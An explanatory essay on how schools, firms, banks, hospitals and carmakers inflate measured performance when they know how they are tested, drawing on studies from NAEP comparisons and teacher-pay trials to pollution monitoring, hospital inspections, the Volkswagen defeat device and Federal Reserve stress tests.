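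Other differences have nothing to do with teaching. The two programmes may exclude different pupils, as in Kentucky. States also have to adjust each year's scores for the difficulty of the questions, and errors in that adjustment can look like progress. From 1999 the passing score in Texas began to fall, in some cases to about 50% of the questions. Robert Linn, a testing expert quoted in Education Week (2001), warned that such adjustments work less well when the changes are large. The *Nonpartisan Education Review*, which publishes Phelps's work, faults later comparisons of two tests for not controlling for content or for how schools administered them.

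In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) tested some of these explanations. He found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests, then examined results on individual questions in Texas. NAEP includes open-ended questions and lets pupils use calculators or rulers on some others, but neither difference explained the larger TAAS gains. Differences in the skills covered and the format of the questions explained them among fourth-graders but not among eighth-graders.

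The fourth-grade result only partly supports the Texas scores. Jacob's explanation includes both improvement on the skills that TAAS emphasised and familiarity with the question format. Pupils who improved on those skills had learned something, though less than the headline gain implied. Getting used to a format is much less valuable. The eighth-grade gap could reflect preparation too specific for his categories to capture, cheating, or something else.

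### A comparison across the whole country

Researchers may have picked unusual states for these studies. The newest comparison, *Two Watches* (2026), covers every state and Washington, D.C. In it, reardon, Ho and Min matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with the changes on NAEP for the same grade and subject. They excluded the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and periods when a state changed its test or standards.

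State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, a gap of about 0.05. Two earlier studies of selected states, one of them Jacob's, found a larger gap of 0.08. A state that kept up a gap of 0.05 for ten years would accumulate an illusory gain of 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in an experiment in Tennessee. In the period since 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.008, so on average none of the reported progress appeared on NAEP.

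The gap varied in size and was zero between 2011 and 2013, which would be surprising if high-stakes testing always inflated scores at a steady rate. Reardon and colleagues do not claim that gaming explains the average gap. State tests may follow what schools teach more closely than NAEP does. They also note that some state English tests include writing, which may help explain why state and NAEP trends agree less well in reading than in mathematics.

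By their estimates, a state whose own scores have risen by 0.10 more than other states' since 2015 could expect its NAEP gain to be only about 0.02 larger. The difference is this small partly because of errors in the state scores, particularly in linking one year's test to the next. If such errors account for about half of the variation in state trends, the most pessimistic case reardon and colleagues tried, a real gain of 0.10 on the state test would carry over as a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 on NAEP.

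NAEP is a rather imprecise check on any one state because it tests only about 1,750 pupils per grade and subject. The typical error in a state's two-year change is about 0.045 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average gap. With an error that large, Kentucky's slight decline between 1992 and 1994 could easily have been chance, but the differences in Texas were too large for that. The national comparison avoids the problem by pooling hundreds of changes, but it can't show which states had inflated their scores.

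It also cannot show what happens when a state replaces its test, because reardon and colleagues had to leave those periods out. In the unnamed district of 1991, the new test wiped out the old advantage, and the schools soon built another. If the same thing happens in states, changing tests periodically removes the gap measured while they stay the same.

Pressure on schools may still improve learning, even though carry-over is low. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) compared NAEP trends in states that already had school-accountability systems with trends in states that had to create them under a 2002 federal law. They concluded that the law had improved mathematics scores, especially in fourth grade, but found no evidence of gains in reading. Inflated state test scores could not have produced the mathematics gains, because the study measured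 achievement with NAEP.

### Paying teachers in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh

American comparisons lack a randomly chosen control group. Two trials that paid teachers for their pupils' results had one, and their findings differed.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a trial in rural Kenya, where a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of 100 primary schools for two years. The prizes, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, went to teachers at the schools with the best or most improved results on the government's district exams. By the second year, pupils at the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on those exams, and more of them took the exams, since the prize formula penalised absences. On separate tests that did not affect the prizes, they did no better than other pupils. Their teachers came to work no more often and set no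 more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. The gains did not last after the prizes ended.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes a larger trial in government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. It assigned 200 schools to bonuses, which rewarded either individual teachers or the whole school, and 100 to a control group. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in the control group. They did better both on mechanical questions, which resembled textbook exercises, and on conceptual questions, which required them to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. They also scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

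The amount of money probably does not explain the contrast, since the Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's salary, or roughly a third of a month's. Attendance probably does not explain it either, because the Indian teachers were absent as often as before. They reported giving more extra classes, homework and practice tests.

The test is a more likely explanation for the different results. Kenyan teachers faced an established government exam with a familiar format. The Indian researchers commissioned tests for the trial and included questions that pupils could not answer by rote, so a teacher who drilled the usual exercises would have missed part of the bonus. The pay formulas also differed. In Kenya a school won a prize only if it ranked high enough against others, while in Andhra Pradesh the bonus grew with each point of average improvement above a threshold. A Kenyan teacher in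 a middling school could not tell whether an extra month of good teaching would earn anything. We cannot tell from two trials in two countries how much each difference mattered. A trial that offered the same bonus in the same district for two kinds of test would be more informative.

The Indian evidence also has a weakness as a second measurement. The conceptual questions counted towards the bonus, so teachers had a reason to prepare pupils for them. Science and social studies did not count towards it, but they were different subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggested that better reading and arithmetic could have helped pupils with both, and practice at taking tests could have helped too.

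### What a partial carry-over means

Usually only some of the gain carries over, which fits the economic models in which people divide limited hours between learning and gaming. The estimated share depends on whether the national gain is subtracted first. In reading, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.13 on NAEP and 0.31 on TAAS, so about two-fifths of the gain carried over. White pupils across the country gained about 0.05 on NAEP over the same years, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share to a little under a third.

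The share of a gain that carries over can differ from the share that comes from learning, because the second test may miss some real learning and some gaming may raise scores on both tests. Suppose that in two schools, scores rise by 10 points on the rewarded test and 4 points on the second. In the first school, pupils gained 5 points on the rewarded test from learning, 4 from tricks specific to that test and 1 from general test-taking technique. The second test covers material worth 3 of the 5 points of learning, and technique adds 1 point. In the other school, pupils gained 1 point from learning that both tests cover, 6 from specific tricks and 3 from technique, so learning adds 1 point on the second test and technique adds 3. The carry-over is the same in both schools, although pupils in the first gained five times as many points from learning.

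A second test in a very different format would separate these schools better, because technique would help less. Klein and colleagues' study of 20 Texas schools included a science test in which pupils carried out experiments and wrote up what they found. Being good at eliminating wrong answers is little help on such a test. But the more a second test differs from the first, the more likely it is that the two measure different things. Testing pupils again later is another way to check. The Kenyan pupils lost their advantage once the prizes stopped, which suggests they hadn't learned much that lasted.

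## Predictable and unpredictable exam questions

Most exams change little from year to year, so teachers can concentrate on the topics and question types that recur and neglect the rest of the subject. This helps explain why gains on one test often fail to carry over to another. Researchers have studied this by comparing results on individual questions, and several countries have tried to make their exams less predictable.

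### How an exam repeats itself

*The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) traces how a subject is narrowed in stages, using the tests of two American states. A state first writes standards, its official list of what pupils should learn, and leaves out part of the subject. The test writers then decide which standards to test and how often. The wording of a standard can narrow the subject further, and so can the questions. For instance, a standard may expect pupils to rotate and enlarge shapes on a grid, while the test questions cover only rotations.

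Testing only a few topics does little harm when nobody prepares for the test. Pupils who are good at rotations are usually good at enlargements too, so a few questions can show how well they know the whole subject. Once teachers know that rotations will appear and enlargements won't, they can improve pupils' rotations and neglect enlargements, and the score no longer measures both well.

Some of the repetition is accidental, because question writers run short of time, money or ideas. But Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that some is deliberate, since similar papers make results easier to compare from year to year. The Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, has developed templates for producing near-copies of its questions. Marking guides are repetitive too. One teacher told researchers,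 "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

### One skill, two questions

A typical question on Pythagoras' theorem gives the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle as 6 cm and 8 cm and asks for the longest side. The squares of the shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, so the answer is √(36 + 64), or 10 cm. Question writers choose such numbers because pupils without calculators cannot work out most square roots. Only a few small combinations give whole numbers, and the most common are multiples of 3, 4 and 5 or of 5, 12 and 13. A preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts told pupils to just use these ratios. A pupil who has memorised them can double 3, 4 and 5 to get 10 without knowing the theorem.

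Suppose the exam instead allows calculators and asks how long a diagonal brace must be to cross a gate 4 feet wide and 5 feet high. The theorem gives √(16 + 25), or about 6.4 feet. A pupil who knows only the ratios may see 4 and 5 and answer 3, which would make the brace shorter than either side of the gate.

Koretz and Béguin describe the difference with two kinds of weight. A test is a collection of "performance elements", meaning anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. The test weight of an element is the rate at which the score rises as a pupil gets better at it:

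λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

Here ζ is the score and πᵢ is the pupil's performance on element *i*. Each element also has an inference weight, which is how much it matters to what the score is supposed to show. Memorised ratios have a positive test weight on the usual paper but an inference weight of zero. Enlargements have a positive inference weight, but their test weight is zero if they never appear.

Teachers who respond to the test weights can inflate scores in two ways. They can move lessons from enlargements to rotations, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation, and the marks for rotations will still be accurate. Or they can coach pupils in incidental details such as the ratios, in which case even the marks for Pythagoras' theorem overstate how well pupils know it.

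Familiar wording also helps candidates much older than school pupils. In a 2004 study of mathematics questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admission test, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless found that near-copies of other questions were generally easier than questions that used the same mathematics in a different style.

### Scores on the standards that kept returning

*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) analysed results on individual questions from New York, Massachusetts and Texas. The states consistently tested some standards and left out others, so a small number of standards typically supplied a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in previous years.

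Teachers had probably concentrated on those standards. But the states may also have tested most often the skills that schools would have taught thoroughly anyway, so pupils would have done well on them without special preparation. Changes over time are better evidence. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Shen which found that schools improved more on questions that were easier to teach to, especially in disadvantaged areas. It also cites a study which found that black and Hispanic pupils in New York had narrowed the gap in mathematics scores by improving on the predictably tested standards. Those pupils may well have learned the skills tested, but the smaller gap overstated how far they had caught up in mathematics as a whole.

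During the first three years of New York's testing programme, the average score in eighth-grade mathematics rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. According to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, the results between 2007 and 2009 made pupils who hadn't learned much look as if they had. The state's education leaders acknowledged that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests.

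### Unfamiliar questions in the live exam

NAEP could reveal the problem in New York but could not show which schools had it. It covers only three grades, and not every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed "self-monitoring assessments", which place some unfamiliar questions in the live exam. Some cover material that the exam usually leaves out, and others present familiar material in a new way. A pupil who has learned the subject should do about as well on them as on ordinary questions of equal difficulty, while a coached pupil should do worse. Pupils also have no reason to try less hard on the unfamiliar questions, as they might on a separate test without stakes.

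The researchers hoped to locate score inflation school by school, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), the record of the grant that paid for much of the research. New York let them try the idea in mathematics in grades 4, 7 and 8. In the first pilot, they put six unfamiliar questions into each version of a trial paper that did not count. In the second, they added up to four such questions to each version of the live exam. In the third, they used questions that the state itself had added on standards it had never tested before.

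Pupils may score lower on the unfamiliar questions because those questions are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that anyone coached them. The gate question, for example, requires pupils to picture a diagonal and round a decimal. New York had no results from before teachers began preparing for the test, which would have shown how much harder the unfamiliar questions were.

Koretz and colleagues dealt with this by comparing other pupils with those who had missed the "proficient" mark by no more than three points the year before. Schools had a strong reason to coach these pupils, since a few more marks would move them into the category that counted most in judging the school. If most pupils get 70% on the ordinary questions and 60% on the unfamiliar ones, while those just below the mark get 65% and 50%, the second group's gap is five points wider. Extra difficulty would explain this only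 if the unfamiliar questions were especially hard for that group.

In grade 4, all seven versions of the test that the researchers kept showed a wider gap for pupils who had just missed the mark, and each result was statistically significant. In the largest of the three pilots, the gap in that grade was also wider for poor pupils, but the difference was about a third as large. In grade 7, only two versions were usable, and both showed a wider gap for pupils just below the mark. In grade 8, the gap was wider in one version that the researchers had put into the live exam, but there was essentially no difference in the other.

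The researchers discarded nearly half of the versions because the gaps were too unreliable. They kept any version that reached 0.05 on a scale where 0 means that differences between pupils' gaps are pure chance and 1 means that chance plays no part. When a pupil answers only four or six unfamiliar questions, one lucky guess can decide a large share of the marks. Averaging over a school removes some of this noise, but the results for schools were less consistent than those for pupils. The pilots therefore support the principle, but they did not produce a measure that could fairly be used to accuse a particular school of inflating its scores.

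Some of the unfamiliar questions were probably too similar to the ordinary ones. The researchers had changed as little as possible to rule out other causes for any difference in results, and in grade 7 most versions of the new questions were hardly more difficult than the ordinary ones. In grade 8, the state's own reform may have removed the contrast. Its new test seems to have been less predictable throughout, so the questions on previously untested standards no longer stood out.

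The method also misses general test-taking technique. Nearly all the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, like most of the exam, so a pupil who was good at eliminating wrong answers had much the same advantage on both.

### The sawtooth in England

When England reforms an exam, results tend to dip in the first year and then recover, so a graph of them looks like the teeth of a saw. Cuff, Meadows and Black (2019), in *An investigation into the Sawtooth Effect in secondary school assessments in England*, studied this pattern in GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18, and found that results took about three years to recover.

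The dip is hard to see in the published grades because the regulator, Ofqual, tries to protect the first pupils to take a new exam. If they seem as able as the previous year's pupils, Ofqual expects about the same share of them to get each grade, even if their marks are lower. The minimum mark for a grade might fall from 60 to 55 in the first year, then rise again as schools get used to the exam. Without this adjustment, the first pupils would get worse grades just because the exam was new.

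The recovery may have several causes. Teaching really improves as new textbooks appear and as teachers who have taught a new syllabus twice know which parts confuse pupils and can explain them better. Teachers also collect past papers and learn what the examiners reward, which may raise marks without adding much knowledge of the subject. A pupil who learns what a badly worded type of question requires falls somewhere between these two cases, because the old mark understated what that pupil knew.

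So we cannot use the fall in marks to measure how much the old scores were inflated, or the later rise to measure how much gaming has returned. Since 2017, England has also run a National Reference Test in English and mathematics, though it has no equivalent for other subjects. The test samples pupils in their GCSE year and has no consequences for them. Its questions stay secret, so teachers cannot build up a stock of past papers. If GCSE marks in English or mathematics recovered after a reform while results on this test stayed flat, familiarity with the exam would be the more likely explanation.

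### Eight poets in Ireland

Irish pupils finish school with the Leaving Certificate, which decides most university places. Newspapers and private tutors predict what will come up, and many people have complained that pupils succeed by memorising prepared answers. A team from Oxford and Queen's University Belfast concluded in *Predictability in the Irish Leaving Certificate* (Baird, Hopfenbeck and colleagues, 2014) that the exams were not unduly predictable on the whole. They also recommended that the papers do more to test higher-order thinking.

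The review treated some predictability as desirable. Candidates should know how long a paper is, what kinds of answer it requires and how examiners will mark it. Otherwise, the exam partly tests how well they cope with surprises. Predictability does harm when it lets candidates skip parts of the course or reproduce answers they do not understand.

The higher-level English paper shows why unpredictable topics may not be enough to prevent skipping. At the time, the syllabus listed eight poets, four of them appeared on the paper, and each candidate wrote about one. If the examiners had chosen at random, a candidate who had studied only two poets would have had a 79% chance of finding at least one on the paper. Studying three raised the chance to 93%, and studying five made it certain, so candidates could safely leave out three poets without relying on a newspaper's predictions. Removing the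 choice of question would have made skipping much riskier, but it would also have made luck more important for candidates who had studied most of the course.

Setting a question on an unexpected poet does not stop candidates from using memorised answers either. They can learn an essay on each of five poets and adjust the opening to fit the question. To prevent this, examiners would have to ask something that a prepared essay cannot answer, and mark down candidates who recite one anyway.

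### Indonesia's item bank

In Indonesia the problem was outright cheating. Leaked answer keys were common in the national exams, and teachers and officials as well as pupils benefited from high scores. From 2015 the government moved schools in stages from paper to computer-based exams, with questions drawn from a large bank. Stolen answer keys were then of little use because nobody knew which questions a pupil would get, and teachers could no longer change pupils' answers after the exam.

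Berkhout and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, found that scores in junior secondary schools fell sharply after the switch to computer-based exams. The fall was largest in schools where earlier answers had shown signs of cheating, such as improbable similarities between pupils. Pupils' difficulty with computers is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, because it should also have lowered scores in honest schools.

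Chicago used a similar idea in 2002. Researchers had developed a way to identify classrooms where teachers had probably cheated on a standard test, and the school authorities let them help design a retest. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reports that the results strongly supported the method. A properly controlled retest exposes cheating more cheaply than a new national exam, but only after the cheating has happened.

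Scores in Indonesia later recovered. Berkhout and colleagues interpret this as a sign that pupils and teachers put more effort into learning once cheating had become difficult. That is plausible, but the recovery was measured on the new computer-based exam, so it could also partly reflect practice with the format and growing familiarity with the kinds of question in the bank. The fall in scores is therefore stronger evidence of past cheating than the recovery is of new learning.

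### Where the preparation goes next

Unpredictable questions worked best against preparation that depended on knowing exactly what would be on the paper. An answer key is useless for an unknown set of questions, and knowing the Pythagorean ratios does not help with the gate question. In both cases, changing the questions also reveals what was wrong with the old scores, even if nobody learns more afterwards.

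Preparation for less exact patterns is harder to stop, because a bank of thousands of questions may still contain only fifty types. If calculator questions about gates and ladders replace the old triangles, teachers can drill pupils to square two numbers, add them and press the square-root key. This drill is closer to the theorem than a list of ratios is, so preparation can improve while remaining narrow. But the drill would fail if the next exam gave the longest side and asked for one of the others. Unfamiliar questions in self-monitoring assessments will likewise become part of the pattern unless the testers keep replacing them.

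How far this process can go depends on the subject. If an exam varies so widely that students can prepare for every type of question only by learning the subject, the examiners have succeeded. But even when topics and phrasing vary, almost every written exam rewards good timing and the ability to work out what the examiner wants, and none of these reforms removed that advantage.

### The price of surprise

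Testers repeat some questions from year to year so they can compare scores, but students can be coached on those questions. The comparison also becomes less reliable if the new exam is so different that the repeated questions no longer represent it. New York had an additional difficulty because a state law required it to publish all its test questions. Daniel Koretz, who led the analysis of the state's scores, thought this might have caused an error in linking one year's scores to the next, Chalkbeat reported.

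Testers can try out new questions in a separate session that does not count. But if pupils don't try in that session, the questions look harder than they are. When other pupils later do better on them in the live exam, the testers may mistake greater effort for progress. Mixing trial questions into the live exam avoids this problem but takes up space in the exam. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from a standard handbook, recommends planning for such problems when designing a test instead of leaving them to whoever later uses the scores to judge schools.

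Unpredictable questions can also harm candidates. Those who find the subject hardest may give up if they cannot tell what to study, as in Lazear's model of secret exam topics. A sudden change also hurts pupils whose teachers relied most on the old patterns. The New York evidence suggests that many of these pupils are in poor schools, and they did not choose how their teachers prepared them. Keeping the old exam would not help them learn the neglected material, but the state can give schools time and varied sample questions before it attaches consequences to the new exam.

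A reform that reaches some schools before others is unfair in a different way. Indonesian pupils used their exam scores to compete for places in senior secondary schools. While some schools had moved to computer-based exams and others still used paper, a pupil with an honest score could lose a place to one who had a leaked answer key.

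## Inspections, emissions tests and bank supervision

Organisations such as banks and hospitals operate whether or not anyone is inspecting them, so researchers can compare how they behave under different inspectors, or on days with and without an inspection. These comparisons depend on accurate records of what happened, and in some of these studies the inspectors wrote the records themselves.

### One bank, two supervisors

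Most American banks have state charters. A state agency and a federal one take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in danger of failing). The law fixes the alternation, so a bank can't choose the gentler examiner after a bad year.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same bank. The sample consisted of state banks from 1996 to 2010 with assets below $10 billion and a rating of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often.

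Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more bad and overdue loans, lower profits relative to their assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the taxpayer have to.) A change of examiner does not make borrowers stop paying, so the banks were probably admitting to bad loans they already had. The higher capital ratios may reflect a real change, since admitting losses would normally lower the ratio.

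Bank failures provide a rough check on the ratings. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more failures and more problem banks, and leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress there later. The state examiners' more favourable ratings were therefore less accurate than the federal ones. An early version of the study suggested that industry influence over regulators explained some of the leniency. By 2013 Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a later job in banking. They pointed instead to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and funding.

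The study used alternation to measure differences between examiners. It had no comparable group of banks with a single examiner, so it can't show whether alternation made banks safer. It does show that a bank can adjust to two examiners in turn when it knows which one is coming. The audit firms in Gujarat adjusted in a similar way, reporting honestly on one group of plants and leniently on another.

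### Factory auditors who come back

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often hire private auditors to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had been to the supplier before. They also recorded fewer when the supplier paid for the audit, when the team was all male, and when its members had less experience or training.

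A returning team may find fewer violations because it has grown friendly or careless, or because the factory has fixed what the team found last time. The fair comparison is with a new team at a factory that auditors have visited as often. Even then, the data contain only the violations auditors recorded. Nobody went back to count violations such as blocked fire exits, so the study doesn't measure how well factories actually complied.

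The result on training is a reason for caution about rotating auditors, since a new team may also be less skilled. In a companion study of thousands of audits, Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach, and most when both were true.

### Clean air one day in six

Under the American Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellites, which measure particles whether or not the ground monitor is running. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The working week cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often.

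The gap was wider in periods of high pollution, when a city was more likely to exceed the federal limit. Cities also issued more public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which led Zou to suspect that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association notes that the areas with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

Even a difference of 1.6% can matter near a limit. Suppose the limit is 100, and a city's air measures 99 on the monitored day and 101 on each of the other five days. The official average is 99 and the true average is 100.7, so the city passes when it should fail. The readings are accurate, and the error comes from treating the monitored day as typical.

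If officials chose the monitoring days at random and kept them secret, a polluter could no longer plan to cut emissions only on the 61 monitored days of the year. Running every monitor daily would also prevent this but would cost more. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, the law firm Mitchell Williams' summary of a federal inspector general's report on the problem, mentions sites that operate every 3, 6 or 12 days.

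Neither remedy works if the people being judged can switch off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City whose operators were suspected of shutting it down during a 2013 traffic jam. It collected a third fewer samples on days when the local government had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment may fail more often in hot, dirty weather, so the pattern doesn't prove intent at any single monitor. But turning off a monitor improves a city's record without reducing pollution at all, whereas the polluters who cleaned up one day in six did reduce it on those days.

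China assigned private firms to operate its air pollution monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found no visible connection between these assignments and a city's economy or environment. Some cities then awarded other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. Officials who could still hope for promotion did this, but not those aged 58 and older. This pattern shows that a city can try to win favor with an evaluator it did not choose. Recorded pollution dropped around the time a city signed such a contract, but the drop alone does not show whether the air got cleaner or the firm became more helpful to the city.

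### What happens in an inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without warning. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, asked whether patients fared differently during these inspections. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

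Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks, or 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap in those hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. The number of admissions did not change noticeably, which makes it less likely that hospitals turned away their sickest patients during inspections.

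Deaths are a better measure than anything in an inspector's report, because a hospital can't reduce them by tidying its files. The improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers thought staff may simply have been more vigilant. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compared staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

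Hospitals cannot teach doctors new medicine, buy new equipment or recruit better surgeons within hours of the inspectors' arrival. If care was better that week, the staff must already have known how to provide it. If the inspection had changed their motives permanently, care would have stayed better in the weeks that followed. The study therefore suggests that hospitals already had the competence and used more of it while inspectors were watching. They might not have been able to keep this up all year, however, because senior doctors may have postponed paperwork and holidays to be on the wards and would eventually have had to catch up.

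Teaching hospitals could avoid an estimated 3,600 deaths a year if they stayed as vigilant as they are during inspections. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections* reports that the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week like an inspection week. Following this advice may be expensive if the extra attention came from overtime, or very cheap if it came from nurses having fewer interruptions, but the study could not determine which.

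Preparing for accreditation might also improve care permanently. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Several of the studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that did not. Well-run hospitals may be better at both compliance and medicine, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effects of inspections.

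### The car that knew it was in a laboratory

For about 25 years, Europe tested new car models on one fixed laboratory cycle. A driver followed a set pattern of speeds on rollers for just under 20 minutes, in a room between 20 and 30°C. Every manufacturer knew the exact pattern. The tests measured both harmful gases and fuel use, and the results for the two have since diverged.

Nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, come mainly from diesel engines. From 2014, new diesel models could emit no more than 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road measurements of 15 modern diesels and found that they emitted about seven times that limit on average. Engineers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on American roads for the same group and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the American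 limit.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests. The software used the car's speed, the engine's running time, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its pollution controls fully when these signals matched a test. Otherwise it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Like the hospitals, the cars could do better than they usually did, and running the controls all the time would have cost the company something in fuel, fluid or wear. But the cars switched automatically, so drivers didn't have to decide anything.

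Some other manufacturers designed emissions controls that worked well at laboratory temperatures and much less well in cool weather, so their cars didn't need to detect the test.

Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The trip takes 90 minutes to two hours and covers town streets, country roads and motorways, in whatever traffic and weather occur that day. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 the maximum for new models was 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. A car at the average of the 2014 road measurements would have had to cut its emissions by 70% to meet even the first maximum. Roadside instruments that sample the exhaust of passing cars have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from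 earlier models built to the same laboratory limit. These readings are a good second measurement because neither the driver nor the manufacturer knows when a car will be sampled.

Testing became more varied, but the scandal also brought fines, prosecutions and closer checks, any of which could have made manufacturers more careful. The rules for the road test also exclude extreme temperatures and very aggressive driving, so a manufacturer can still design for the conditions they allow.

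Fuel use is a useful contrast because Europe replaced one fixed laboratory cycle with another, which was longer and faster, from 2017. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new cars in 2001 used about 9% more fuel on the road than their official figures, and that this gap had reached 42% by 2015. Manufacturers had found many small advantages that the test rules allowed. Under the new cycle, the same group put the gap at about 8% for cars sold in 2018 and 14% for those sold in 2022. The new test removed most of the gap, which then began to widen again, much as scores on a new school exam rise once teachers get to know it.

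Fuel meters built into newer cars show larger gaps. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol models used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, largely because those figures assume that owners charge them far more often than they do. Varying the test cycle would not close that gap.

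### Should banks see the marking scheme?

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, tests large banks each year against an imaginary recession. In 2026 it tested 32 banks on a scenario in which unemployment rises to 10%, with trouble in property and corporate debt (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury when the test began in 2009, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that it started as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks.

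Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. If a bank's capital falls from 13% to 9.5% in the test, and its planned dividends come to 0.5%, the buffer is 4%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point is $5 billion.

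The Federal Reserve has long told banks the stress-test scenario by mid-February, but it kept the models it uses to turn a scenario into losses mostly secret. The banks therefore resemble the cautious worker in the economic models of secrecy, who puts some effort into every task because the worker doesn't know how much each one counts.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, opposed publishing the models because he expected banks to game them. Suppose the model predicts losses of 3% on one type of loan and 6% on another, but both would lose 6% in a real recession. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second type to the first lowers its predicted losses by $1.5 billion without changing its true losses. If every large bank read the same model and made the same move, they would all enter the recession holding the loans whose losses the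 model underestimated.

Barr also objects that publication makes a test go stale. If the Federal Reserve must invite comments on every important change, he argues, it will make fewer changes and test banks against outdated risks. One precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, whose regulator had published its model in full. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator left the model largely unchanged while the mortgage market changed. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over in 2008. This is good evidence that a published test can go stale, but weaker evidence about deliberate gaming.

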